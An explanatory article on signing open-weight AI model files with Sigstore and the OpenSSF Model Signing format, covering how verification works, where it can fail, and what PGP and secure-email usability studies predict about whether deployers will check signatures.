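# Will deployers check signatures on AI model weights? What the PGP usability studies predict

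## What a signature on model weights proves and how it is checked

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to the files of a trained machine-learning model, so that whoever runs the model can confirm that the files are the ones its publisher released. Those files consist mostly of weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine what the model does. Some publishers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have begun to sign them. A signature protects people only if a person or a program checks it, and sceptics doubt that many will. They often point to studies of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program and format for encrypting and signing email and files with keys that users manage themselves. How far those studies apply to models depends on what checking a model's signature involves.

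Suppose an insurance company wants to run a language model on its own servers. One of its engineers picks a model from IBM's Granite family, copies the folder from Hugging Face, a public hub where publishers post models, and connects it to the tool that staff use to search old claims. The company is now a deployer, meaning that it runs a model someone else trained. Before reaching the company's servers, the files passed through IBM's publishing process, the hub's storage, a network connection and perhaps an internal file store, and anyone who controlled one of these could have changed them. Google, which helped write the main model-signing library, says such a person might alter the weights slightly, build in behaviour that only certain inputs set off, or plant code in the saved file. The engineer will not find any of these changes by opening the file and looking at it.

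### Hashes, keys, certificates and the public log

A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. If the engineer's hash of a weight file matches IBM's, the two files are the same. But the engineer needs a trustworthy source for IBM's hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a hub can often replace the hash beside it. A hash that the company recorded at its first download can show that the file has not changed since, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, an essay on software packages, but it cannot show that the file was the right one to begin with.

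A signature deals with this by means of two related keys, each in effect a very long number. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over the file's hash. Anyone who holds the matching public key can then confirm that the signature came from that private key and belongs to that hash. This still leaves the matter of whose key it is. Anyone with a computer can make a key pair and sign with it, just as anyone can write "Santa Claus" at the bottom of a card, the comparison in NYU's *Santa's signatures part 1* (2021). A certificate supplies the missing link. It is a signed statement, from an authority that the verifier already trusts, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. (The verifier is whoever or whatever carries out the check: a person, a program or an AI agent.)

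A publisher that uses the same signing key for years can lose it, or a thief can copy it. The publisher must then persuade everyone to accept a new key without looking like an impostor. Sigstore, a free signing service backed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), ties signatures to login accounts instead. The signer logs in, for instance with a Google or GitHub account, and the signing program creates a new key pair in memory. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, confirms the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account name. The program signs the model, then deletes the private key. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page.

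A public log lets someone who downloads the model a year later check the signature even though the certificate has expired. The signing program sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to the log, which stamps each entry with the time and allows nobody to change or remove old entries. The verifier uses that time to confirm that the certificate was valid when the model was signed. IBM can also search the log for signatures that someone else made under its account name. Sigstore's *Security model* makes account owners, not the certificate authority, responsible for this monitoring.

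A Granite folder contains weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which turns text into the units that the model processes) and various smaller files. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine validly signed files from different releases into a model that the publisher never assembled. The OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, prevents this by having the publisher sign a single list of the hashes of all the files. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to alter or repackage the model, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. This file, called the signature bundle, contains the list, the signature over it and the material for checking the signature. With Sigstore, that material is the certificate and the details of the log entry.

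### The check, step by step

The engineer first gets the complete model folder and the signature bundle. IBM, which still labels model signing an experimental feature, tells Granite users to make sure they have not added, removed or modified any file. It also tells them to fetch the weights with Git LFS, an add-on that stores large files outside the ordinary Git repository. Without Git LFS, the folder may contain short placeholder files instead of the weights, and the check will fail even if nobody has tampered with the model.

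The verifier next needs an expected identity, which is the key, certificate or account name they have decided in advance must have made the signature. With Sigstore, it consists of an account name and the login provider that vouches for the account. The provider alone is not enough because anyone can open an account at many providers. Sigstore also asks verifiers to consider which installation of its service they trust, because anyone can set one up, though most people can keep the default, which is the public one. The account and provider have no default. In the library's Python interface, signing works with default settings, but the user must always configure verification because, according to the documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), no sensible defaults exist.

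With the web address of IBM's login service stored in a variable called PROVIDER, the command that IBM gives for Granite amounts to this:

```
model_signing verify sigstore . \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER" \
  --signature model.sig \
  --ignore-paths .git \
  --ignore-paths .gitattributes
```

`verify sigstore` checks a Sigstore signature, and the dot refers to the current folder, which contains the model. `--identity` specifies the account that must have signed, and `--identity_provider` specifies the service that must have confirmed the login. `--signature` points to the bundle. The two `--ignore-paths` entries exclude Git's files, which are not part of the model. Option spellings vary slightly between versions of the tool. Red Hat's preview version, for example, documents `--identity-provider`, with a hyphen. If a publisher signs with an ordinary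 certificate, the verifier supplies a certificate instead of the account and provider. NVIDIA publishes one for the models in its NGC catalogue.

The program first checks the bundle, confirming that Sigstore's authority issued the certificate, that the account and provider in the certificate match the ones on the command line, that the signature fits the certificate's public key, and that the signing appears in the public log. It recognises the authority using a set of trusted keys that Sigstore distributes separately from any model. An attacker can write a certificate with IBM's account name in it but cannot sign it with the authority's key.

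If all of that holds, the program reads the model itself and computes the hash of every file, which is the slow part for a large model. Kliukovkin, an engineer who contributes to the model-serving platform KServe, timed it in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) on 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the files in a separate pass afterwards added about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. Hashing the bytes as they arrived added less than 0.1 per cent. Kliukovkin's test disk was fairly slow, so these times would be shorter on better hardware. He did not time the signature check, which takes no longer for a larger model. A command like IBM's works on a folder that is already on disk, so it needs the separate pass.

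The program then compares its own hashes with the signed list. The check fails if a listed file is changed or missing. It also fails if the folder contains a file that isn't on the list, unless the user chooses to ignore such files. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added that option, according to Sigstore's *Releases* page. The option is useful to an engineer who keeps notes beside the model, but it also stops the check from reporting an extra file planted by an attacker.

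Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing and checking on a small Granite model. After the model is signed, the check returns "Verification succeeded". After one file, config.json, is deleted, the same command returns "Signature mismatch". That message is slightly misleading, because the signature itself is still valid, but the folder no longer matches the signed list of files. Version 1.1.0 made these error messages more detailed, which should help users tell an incomplete download from a more serious problem.

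### What a valid result establishes

When the check on Granite succeeds, the engineer knows that the files in the folder are, byte for byte, the files that someone signed while logged in as Granite.Preview@ibm.com. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes this as a guarantee that nobody tampered with the files between the signing and the check. This holds even if the company copied the folder from an unknown mirror or a stranger's disk.

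The check can't detect anything that went wrong before the signing. If an attacker swaps a backdoored copy of the Granite weights into the hub after IBM has signed, the hashes no longer match and the check fails, but if the attacker slips the same copy into IBM's release folder before IBM signs, every hash matches and the check succeeds. Google therefore assumes, in its account of the benefits, that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI wants publishers to sign as early as possible, at the end of training and again at publication, so that an insider has less time to interfere. Even then, a model that learned something harmful from poisoned training data would still get a valid signature.

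Signing also does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, all of which depend on the data and the training, according to the Coalition's paper. A publisher can sign further claims, such as a provenance attestation, which states how someone made an artifact, from which inputs and by whom. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes attestations for ordinary software that name the source code and the build process. The Coalition would also like to see signed benchmark scores. But a signature on a claim shows only who made the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the Coalition's remedy is for users to trust that signer less.

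The signer may also not be the person the verifier has in mind. Sigstore has no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who gets into the signer's login account can obtain a genuine certificate. *Security model* acknowledges this and relies on the log to expose the misuse, which works only if somebody reads the log. Even then, deployers may already have loaded the model. Some software package registries have a similar weakness because they sign whatever their users upload. Nesbitt notes that a release pushed with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a real one.

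The command above specifies a signer but not which model or version the signer should have signed, so any model that the account has ever signed will pass. An attacker who controls the storage can exploit this without stealing anything, by replacing the current release with an older one that has a known flaw, or with a different model from the same publisher, along with the replacement's authentic signature. Kliukovkin proposes that serving platforms also compare the model's name and, where possible, its version with what the deployer expects. He leaves open how a platform should make sure that a release is recent.

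The guarantee also covers only the listed files. Publishers who use OMS can list the whole folder, but many signing arrangements cover only the weights, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). The templates and configuration files, which also affect how the model behaves, can then change without any check failing.

Signing offers considerable protection because a hub or mirror that alters a signed model can't pass it off as the original if the deployer checks the signature. But a distributor can still serve an old release, so the Coalition's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk from a malicious or compromised distributor is too strong.

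### Where a verifier can skip or spoil the check

Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* notes that a signature serves its purpose only when someone verifies it. That person can make a mistake at five points in the procedure.

The verifier first has to find a signature. Because the bundle is a separate file, a model loads without it, and an attacker who controls the storage can delete it. An engineer who does not know that IBM signs its models will not notice that the file is missing.

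Then the verifier has to choose which identity to accept, which requires knowing beforehand who should have signed. Sigstore describes a common failure in which people confirm that somebody signed the software but never check who. Such a check accepts a signature the attacker made from their own account, and it leaves the verifier more confident than before.

Someone must also run the check, and at the right time. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) calls for a check each time anyone uses the model, including when it goes into an application or serves as the starting point for another model. The Coalition says the check should ideally happen just before the model loads into memory, because another program with access to the folder can still change the files after the check. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also allows for the hub to run the check,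 but a deployer who relies on this has to trust the hub again.

A failed check does nothing unless the person or program that receives the result acts on it. Engineers say that a system fails closed if it refuses to load a model when the check fails or cannot take place, and fails open if it loads the model anyway. In version 1.0, the tool's command-line program could report that a failed verification had passed, and also return the exit code that signals success to other software. A deployment script that relied on that code would have loaded the altered model. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.0.1.

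Finally, the signed files have to be the ones the deployer runs. Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized model, a smaller copy with weights stored at lower precision. Its bytes differ from the original's, so the publisher's signature on the original cannot confirm it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature would be just as valid if that person had put a backdoor in the copy.

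## What the PGP and secure email experiments measured

The best-known study of PGP dates from 1999, and a later experiment copied it down to the fictional election campaign. These experiments mostly measured whether people could send encrypted email, which a deployer never has to do. But some experimenters also recorded how people treated other people's keys and signatures. That is much closer to checking a model, so it helps to consider those results separately.

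### Sending secret mail with PGP 5.0

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, chose PGP 5.0 because it had a good interface by the ordinary standards of consumer software. They suspected that those standards were not enough for security, so they began by defining what would be. On their definition, security software is usable if its intended users

1. reliably learn which security tasks they need to perform,
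2. can work out how to perform them successfully,
3. don't make dangerous errors, and
4. are comfortable enough with the interface to go on using it.

The first condition is hard to meet because of what Whitten and Tygar call the unmotivated user property. People use computers to send email or download software, and security is usually a secondary goal. They put off learning about it or assume it is working, and may give up on it if it becomes too annoying. The engineer at the insurance company is in much the same position, because the staff want a tool that searches old claims and nobody has asked for a verified folder.

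The twelve participants were between 20 and 49 years old and included programmers, graphic artists, administrators, a medical student and a writer. All were experienced email users, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send the candidate's itinerary to five colleagues in signed and encrypted email. PGP encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Each participant therefore had to create a key pair, publish the public key, fetch the colleagues' public keys, sign the message and encrypt it. The experimenter answered questions by email in the colleagues' names, revealing as little as the role allowed.

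Four of the twelve participants sent correctly signed and encrypted mail to the team, two of them only after fairly explicit hints. Three others sent the secret unencrypted while exploring the program. Two noticed the mistake immediately, but the third seems to have believed that PGP had encrypted the message automatically. Seven participants at some stage encrypted the message with only their own public key, so none of their colleagues could read it. Another generated key pairs for his colleagues and never recovered from the misunderstanding.

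These are all mistakes a sender makes. Someone checking a signed model doesn't have to create or publish keys or encrypt anything, so the four-in-twelve result doesn't predict how many deployers could carry out the check.

### What the 1999 test left unmeasured

The study contained no attack, which people often miss when they cite it as evidence about signature checking. In the test scenario, every key on the server and every message from a colleague was genuine, so participants had no forgery to catch.

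Participants also did not have to decide to verify anything, because PGP 5.0 had a single button for decrypting and verifying. The four who decrypted a colleague's message therefore also verified its signature, whether they meant to or not. Whitten and Tygar say they could not determine whether these participants knew this or paid any attention to the result. Their review of the interface gives some reason for doubt. The button's picture, an open envelope with a key in it, suggested only decryption, and they thought people could easily take "verify" to mean that the decryption had worked.

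The test came closest to measuring verification in how participants treated their colleagues' keys. Eight participants got these from a key server, a public database where anyone can post a key under any name. Five expressed no concern about whether the keys were genuine. Of the other three, one raised the question in the last five minutes and got no further. Another noticed that all the colleagues' keys had been signed with the campaign manager's key and took this as evidence that the keys were trustworthy. The third became so distressed at not knowing whether to trust the keys that she made no more progress in her last ten minutes. None of the three used PGP's labels that indicate how sure the user can be that a key belongs to the person named on it.

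The participant who relied on the manager's signature had the right idea, but he had no independent way to confirm that the key belonged to the manager. An impostor could have uploaded a set of false keys and used one of them to sign the rest. The sample of eight people was also very small, and some of the five may have had worries they didn't mention.

### Forged mail and coloured borders

*Johnny 2* (Garfinkel and Miller, 2005) kept the election campaign scenario and added an opponent who wanted to steal the candidate's schedule. Subjects used Outlook Express with S/MIME, a certificate-based standard for signed and encrypted mail that many mail programs support. The experimenter had set up the coordinator's certificate beforehand, so subjects did not have to make keys. The fullest account of the experiment is in Garfinkel's MIT thesis, *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems*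 (2005).

The experiment tested key continuity, in which a program remembers the key a correspondent has used and warns the user if it changes. No authority needs to vouch for the key at the start, and the key becomes more trustworthy as the correspondent keeps using it. The prototype, called CoPilot, drew a coloured border around each message. Yellow marked the first signed message from an address, green a later message with the same key, and red a message with a different key. Grey marked an unsigned message from an address that usually sent signed ones.

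The new-key attack came after several genuine messages. It was an email in the name of Paul, the finance manager, signed with a key that Paul had not used before. It said that he was having computer problems and asked for the schedule to be sent to his campaign address and a Hotmail address. In the new-identity attack, "Sarah" wrote from an unfamiliar Hotmail address, with a valid signature for that address, and said she was working at home. In the unsigned-message attack, "Maria", the coordinator's boss, ordered the coordinator to send the schedule to both Paul and Sarah.

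Of the 43 subjects, 14 saw ordinary Outlook Express without borders, 14 saw the borders, and 15 saw the borders and received a written explanation of the colours. The table shows the share of each group that tried to send the schedule to the attacker. The last column is the p-value, roughly the chance of seeing such a difference if the groups did not really differ.

| Attack | No borders | Borders | Borders and explanation | p-value |
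|---|---|---|---|---|
| New key | 71% (10 of 14) | 64% (9 of 14) | 13% (2 of 15) | 0.001 |
| New identity | 79% (11 of 14) | 50% (7 of 14) | 60% (9 of 15) | 0.31 |
| Unsigned message | 75% (9 of 11) | 58% (7 of 12) | 43% (6 of 14) | 0.046 |

The figures are as Garfinkel prints them, although 9 of 11 is 82 per cent, not 75. The totals for the unsigned message are lower because some subjects did not receive it, depending on how they had handled the earlier messages.

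Red borders alone made almost no difference to the new-key attack, but red borders with an explanation defeated it in 13 of 15 cases. The on-screen text with a red border stated only that the address had previously used a different Digital ID (Outlook's name for a certificate). The explanation added that the sender might have moved to another computer or that someone might be impersonating the sender. People could act on the warning once they knew what might have caused it. The "Signature mismatch" message in Red Hat's demonstration has the same shortcoming as CoPilot's unexplained text because it gives no possible causes.

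Neither the borders nor the explanation helped significantly against the new identity attack. The explanation of the yellow border did not mention impersonation, but Garfinkel doubts that this was the reason. Many subjects debated aloud whether the message came from the real Sarah, and many convinced themselves that she had a new address and key because she was using her home computer. A critic might still suspect the wording, because the groups differed significantly only on the two attacks whose colours came with a warning about impersonation.

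Almost everyone also complied with the genuine requests, so the borders did not simply make people refuse everything. But few subjects resisted every attack in the series. Nobody without borders did, and even among those who had the explanation, only a third did.

People's actions also don't reliably show what they noticed. Outlook Express marks signed messages with a small symbol, and nobody in the group without borders noticed that the message from "Maria" lacked it. Most who refused her order did so because they distrusted Hotmail. Similarly, a deployer might reject a tampered model because the download page looks odd, and an observer who counted only refusals would wrongly credit the signature.

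Every subject who had the borders remembered seeing them, but those without the explanation often had not read CoPilot's text. Two subjects pressed a button labelled "stop trusting this ID" because they took the label for an instruction. Some opened the certificate details, but none of them could understand them. Subjects who had examined the first two messages with suspicion lost interest by the third, although they had signed up for a security study and knew that the other campaign might try to steal the schedule.

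The subjects generally understood that a signature identifies the sender, but hardly any realised that it also reveals whether someone has altered the message on the way. Only one raised the possibility of alteration, and it worried her so much that she could not finish the tasks. When a model has passed through a hub and several file stores, its signature mainly guards against alteration.

Many subjects tried to check who was writing to them, using methods they already knew. Twenty-two of the 43 asked to use the telephone, but the experimenter had arranged for it to be out of order. Others wrote to a colleague's campaign address and waited for an answer. One doctoral student did this after the message from "Paul", then mistook the forged order from "Maria" for a reply. The missing signature confused her, but she reasoned that Maria was her boss: "So I will do what she tells me."

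Garfinkel lists several faults in the scenario. The dead telephone confirmed the attackers' story, and the real Maria had also complained of email trouble, so the attackers' excuses sounded familiar. On the other hand, every attacker wanted the schedule sent to Hotmail, so a subject could stay safe by never sending anything there. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low for real mail, and the difference between the groups is more informative than any single figure.

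### Interface design or key certification

Whitten and Tygar blamed PGP's failure on interface design. The program looked simple to anyone who already understood public keys, but it did little to explain them to anyone else. For example, its symbol for signing was a quill pen, which didn't suggest that signing uses a private key. They wanted designers to reduce security functions to a small, accurate model and teach it to users quickly.

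Garfinkel agrees that PGP 5.0 had such flaws but argues that they cannot explain why every other secure mail system built on public keys also failed. All of those systems required Bob to create a key, get it to Alice and convince her that it was his before she could send him an encrypted message. Garfinkel thinks this requirement, which he calls the Public Key Deadlock, hurt the systems more than any icon did. He adds that software could have done nearly everything the 1999 participants struggled with, and that all twelve would probably have succeeded if it had.

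Garfinkel also reinterprets the case of the woman who would not trust the keys. The experimenters had given participants no key fingerprints (short codes for comparing keys) and no way to telephone their colleagues, so as far as she could tell, the opposing campaign might have uploaded every key on the server. She failed by Whitten and Tygar's criteria, but Garfinkel suggests that she may have been the only participant to get it right.

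The two diagnoses lead to different remedies for model signing. If the problem is the interface, the developers of signing tools should write clearer commands and error messages. If the problem is asking people to judge keys at all, the software should record who signed a publisher's earlier releases and involve the engineer only when the signer changes.

In a small 2006 pilot, *Why Johnny Still Can’t Encrypt*, Sheng, Broderick and colleagues gave PGP 9 to six novices. This version had a wizard for creating keys and did much of the encryption in the background, but its method of certifying keys had not changed. Creating keys no longer caused trouble, but none of the six managed to verify one, partly because they did not see why the program required them to "sign" a key to verify it. None managed to sign or encrypt a message either. The signing command was in a menu that appeared only when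 the user right-clicked a small icon at the edge of the screen.

All six participants could decrypt mail, since PGP 9 did it for them. But when the experimenters sent text disguised as a decrypted message, two of five users could not identify the legitimate mail. Sheng and colleagues concluded that key certification was the central problem that PGP 9 had not addressed. That fits Garfinkel's view, but many of the faults they describe are clearly in the interface. A pilot with six people is too small to show which problem matters more.

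Twelve years later, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2018) ran a better-controlled comparison in *A Comparative Usability Study of Key Management in Secure Email*. They built three mail tools that had the same interface but handled keys differently. One used passwords that the correspondents shared, another used a public directory of keys, and the third used a server that derived each person's key from their email address. The 47 pairs of participants rated all three favourably. They liked the server's keys best and the passwords least, so key handling mattered. But each tool also did better than earlier systems that had handled keys in the same way, which suggests that a good interface had helped all three.

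None of the three tools required users to decide whether a stranger's key was genuine, which is the part of the dispute that concerns model signatures, but the participants' comments provide indirect evidence about it. Many understood that keys they generated themselves gave stronger protection, yet they preferred the server's keys because they could send mail without waiting for the recipient to set anything up. Ruoti and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, whose participants saw the security benefit of validating keys by hand but still preferred a key directory. A clearer explanation would not have changed these preferences, because the participants already knew which option was safer.

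PGP's own developers have moved towards Garfinkel's position. Koch, who works on GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP, describes a policy under which the software checks whether a signer is using the same key as before. Koch thinks PGP's traditional scheme, the web of trust, demands too much of users by having them vouch for one another's keys. The new policy cannot expose an attacker who is there from the first message and never leaves. A deployer who downloads a single model from a publisher also has no earlier signature to compare with, so key continuity cannot help until the next release.

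### Four predictions for deployers

The email findings suggest four testable predictions about deployers. They apply when a person decides whether to run a downloaded model, and they do not cover software that automatically refuses unsigned models.

1. Deployers will not notice a missing signature. If an experimenter removed the signature bundle from a model whose publisher normally supplies one, most engineers would load the model without asking where the bundle had gone.

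2. Deployers will accept keys and account names without grounds. Most will copy the expected identity from the page that offers the model, or from the signature itself, and few will confirm it anywhere else.

3. The results of automatic checks will go unread. If a download tool verifies the signature, prints a warning and carries on, most users will not be able to say afterwards what the warning was.

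4. Deployers will believe a new identity with a plausible story. If an unfamiliar account signs a release, and a note explains that the publisher has changed its login provider, most will put the new account name into their command and continue.

The evidence for the first prediction is good, at least for novices. It includes the subjects who overlooked the unsigned order from "Maria" and a survey of eight mail applications in *What is a Secure Email?* (Lausch, Wiese and Roth, 2017). Apple Mail, Thunderbird, Outlook and iOS Mail displayed no indicator when a message was neither signed nor encrypted. Readers had to notice that something was missing, as an engineer must when a model folder has no bundle. The prediction would fail if engineers regularly stopped to look for the bundle when they knew that a publisher signs its models.

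Evidence for the second comes from outside the laboratory. In 2010 somebody made fake keys for everyone at a keysigning party, where PGP users confirm one another's keys in person. One attendee was Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In a mailing-list message, *PGP and Signed Messages*, Schoen (2016) reported that more than a dozen PGP users had since sent him mail he could not read because they had encrypted it with the fake key. Some had believed the key was his, and in other cases their software had fetched it without checking who had signed it. Shortly after he wrote this, a cryptography expert who had done research in the area sent him another such message. This is an anecdote, and Schoen could not count the people who had checked and found the right key. But it shows that knowing how keys work is not enough to make someone check them.

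The evidence for the third prediction is weaker, because Whitten and Tygar could not tell whether anyone read the verification result. The best support comes from the subjects who saw CoPilot's borders and skipped the text. Even people who read an indicator can misread it, partly because mail programs have never had a standard way to show a signature. Lausch and colleagues found a tick inside a seal in Apple Mail, a sealed envelope in Thunderbird, and a mix of padlocks, colours and dots in K-9, an Android program.

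In the 2022 study *I don't know why I check this*, Mayer, Poddebniak and colleagues watched 25 expert Thunderbird users judge whether each of eight emails had a legitimate signature. Four of the signatures were spoofed, and 52 per cent of the users fell for at least one of them. The users tried 23 kinds of check, only eight of which tended to be useful, and the interface often startled, confused or annoyed them. The experimenters had asked them to look at the signatures, so lack of motivation cannot account for the errors. Mayer and colleagues regard the experts' performance as an upper limit for PGP users in general.

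Their result may overstate how hard it is to check signatures on models. The sender of an email controls much of what appears around the signature symbol and can try to imitate the symbol. The model-signing program prints a plain message in a separate window, where someone who tampers with the model has far less influence.

The figures for "Sarah" directly support the fourth prediction, since her new address convinced at least half of every group. Only two subjects noticed that the address misspelled her name, and one of them sent the schedule anyway. More detail on the screen might not have helped. Zheng and Becker (2022), in *Presenting Suspicious Details in User-Facing E-mail Headers Does Not Improve Phishing Detection*, concluded that people fall for fraudulent mail because they do not recognise impersonation tactics. However, people have many innocent reasons to use a new email address.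 Model publishers have fewer reasons to change their signing account, and they can announce a change in several places where an engineer can confirm it.

### How deployers differ from the people in the experiments

Whitten and Tygar chose people who knew nothing about public keys, and Garfinkel and Miller tried to do the same. Many deployers, by contrast, are engineers who use hashes and keys at work. Whitten and Tygar said that other methods of evaluation might suit corporate or military users better. Professionals may do well with the right tool. Lerner and colleagues, whose study Ruoti and colleagues summarise, found that lawyers and journalists could use encrypted mail quickly and correctly when a directory managed the keys. But technical knowledge may not be enough, since the experts who used Thunderbird misjudged signatures.

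A company can also do things that a volunteer alone in a campaign office on the first day could not. It can choose the expected identity once, have a specialist confirm it, give everyone the same command and tell staff what a failure might mean. Garfinkel's subjects seemed comfortable with signatures after less than a minute of training, and the doctoral student who obeyed the false Maria said afterwards that a real campaign would surely have briefed her.

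The tasks also differ. The coordinator had to handle a stream of requests from several people, some urgent, and many subjects felt pressed for time and wanted to help their fictional colleagues. An engineer deals with a handful of publishers, none of whom is the engineer's boss. Nobody can take back a secret after emailing it, whereas an engineer who forgot to check a model last week can still check it today. However, any code an attacker hid in the files may have run by then.

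Some of the differences make the deployer's position worse. Verifying an email takes no noticeable time, but Kliukovkin's separate pass over a large model took about 20 minutes, which gives a busy engineer a reason to skip it. Attacks are also much rarer outside the laboratory. Garfinkel's subjects could encounter three in a session that averaged 40 minutes, and they still lost their suspicion early on. An engineer might check models for years without seeing a forged one, and so has far more time to grow careless.

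The most important difference is probably who makes the final decision. In the email experiments, a person always decided whether to believe a message and send the schedule. Experiments in which people compare checksums of downloaded files are closer to the deployer's task, but a person still has to look at the result. A company can instead write a deployment script that runs the signature check and stops if it fails. Nobody then has to notice a symbol or resist a plausible story while the model is loading, but somebody still has to choose which signer's identity the script will accept.

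## Finding out whether a model is signed

An engineer has to know that a model should have a signature before choosing which signer to accept. Most models probably have none. The tool for signing whole models reached version 1.0 only in 2025, and few publishers have announced that they use it.

### Who signs weights in late 2026

NVIDIA has gone furthest. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has been signing all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, but doesn't say how many that is. Some of these models come from other developers. One of NVIDIA's examples is a Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained. NVIDIA signs just before publication and verifiers use NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match what Meta released.

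On NGC, a signed model has a "Signed" badge on its details page and in its version history, and the command that lists models prints "True" for it in a column headed "Has Signed Version". Judging by that heading, "True" may mean only that some version is signed, so the user still has to check the particular version. The model and its signature also have separate download commands, so a user who runs only the command for the model gets a complete, working model and no signature.

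IBM puts the signature for a Granite model in a file called model.sig. It says the feature is for "security-conscious users" and warns that later changes may break existing procedures. The AI company Cohere also signs the models it posts on Hugging Face, according to Maloney and Parikh's summary of its announcement.

Google tried a different approach with Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which publishers upload a model as usual and Kaggle signs it automatically under the uploader's account. Kaggle then checks the signature and displays the result. The case study calls this an experiment but also lists Kaggle among the hubs that already have OMS, so it is unclear whether an ordinary Kaggle upload gets a signature today.

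Red Hat has only demonstrated signing, on a copy of an IBM model. It said such demonstrations are not part of its supported products unless it says otherwise, and it did not say that it signs the models it publishes.

None of these announcements covers the open-weight models of Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team. These developers may still sign some releases, so a deployer has to check each release for a signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* states that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release, but it gives no count.

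### A signed commit is not a signed model

Hugging Face has a separate signing feature for commits, which are recorded sets of changes to the Git repository that stores each model. Git lets people enter any author name, and Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* invites readers to try committing as Elon Musk. To guard against impersonation, a publisher can sign commits with a PGP key and upload the matching public key to their Hugging Face account. The hub then marks each signed commit "Verified", or "Unverified" if it cannot confirm the signature. It does not mark unsigned commits.

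Suppose a publisher uploads a model's weights in an unsigned commit, then signs a later commit that corrects a spelling mistake in the description. The latest commit is marked "Verified", although the one that added the weights is unsigned. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) warns that mixing signed and unsigned commits in this way weakens the guarantee. An OMS signature avoids this problem because it covers all the files at once.

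A commit signature is also harder for a deployer to use than an OMS bundle. The signature is part of the Git history, so an engineer who copies only the model files loses it, whereas an OMS bundle is an ordinary file that can be copied with them. And when Schorlemmer and colleagues did their work, Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders could not check the "Verified" label themselves.

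Hugging Face does not seem to display any status for OMS signatures. A visitor to a Granite page has to spot model.sig in the list of files and know what it is for.

### How many publishers sign, and what made them start

The best available count of signatures on Hugging Face covers commits. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined artifacts published between January 2015 and December 2023 in four registries with different approaches to signing. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005. Docker Hub, which distributes container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run), has a signing tool built into its command-line program but doesn't require its use. PyPI, the registry for Python packages, began to play down PGP signatures in 2018 and later dropped them. Hugging Face had no policy on signing.

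The researchers could not assign publishers to registries at random, so they ran what they call a quasi-experiment. They compared the registries with one another, and they checked whether signing rates changed in the six months after a new policy, a well-known attack or a new standard. They included only packages with at least five versions, or five commits in the case of Hugging Face, where this left 128,338 models. These are their results for 2023:

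| Registry | What publishers sign | Policy | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged, then removed | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Git commits | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Publishers on Hugging Face made 2.02 million commits that year and signed about 1,240 of them. The hub could verify 296 of those signatures, or about one for every 6,800 commits.

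The scores in the last column need careful interpretation. Docker Hub's tool blocks uploads with bad signatures, so its score was bound to be perfect. On Maven Central, the most common fault was an expired key, which Schorlemmer and colleagues counted as a failure even if the key had been valid at the time of signing. They could not find out what had gone wrong on Hugging Face because the company declined to give them access to the keys. Some publishers may have forgotten to upload theirs, so a low score doesn't mean that three quarters of the signatures were forged.

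Maven Central and PyPI both used PGP signatures, so their publishers had the same kind of keys to manage and the same awkward software. Over the whole nine years, publishers signed 94.1 per cent of artifacts on Maven Central and 1.2 per cent on PyPI. Maven's signing requirement can explain that gap, but PGP's difficulty cannot. The difficulty may instead have affected the quality of the signatures, since more than a quarter of Maven's were faulty even in 2023.

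PyPI's signing rate fell after it removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing. Docker Hub's rose after September 2019, when the site began to show more information about where images came from. That rise may not have lasted, as the 2023 rate of 1.0 per cent was below the 2.5 per cent average for the whole period. There was no discernible effect on signing from the April 2019 intrusion at Docker Hub, which forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, or from the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which led to new government guidance on software security.

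Publishers who had signed once were much more likely to sign again. On Hugging Face, the chance that a commit had a signature was 0.07 per cent overall and 15.1 per cent if an earlier commit to the same model had one. On Docker Hub the figures were 2.47 and 88.3 per cent. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that getting started is the main obstacle. However, people who sign once may be those who already cared about signatures, in which case persuading a reluctant publisher to sign once would achieve less than these figures suggest.

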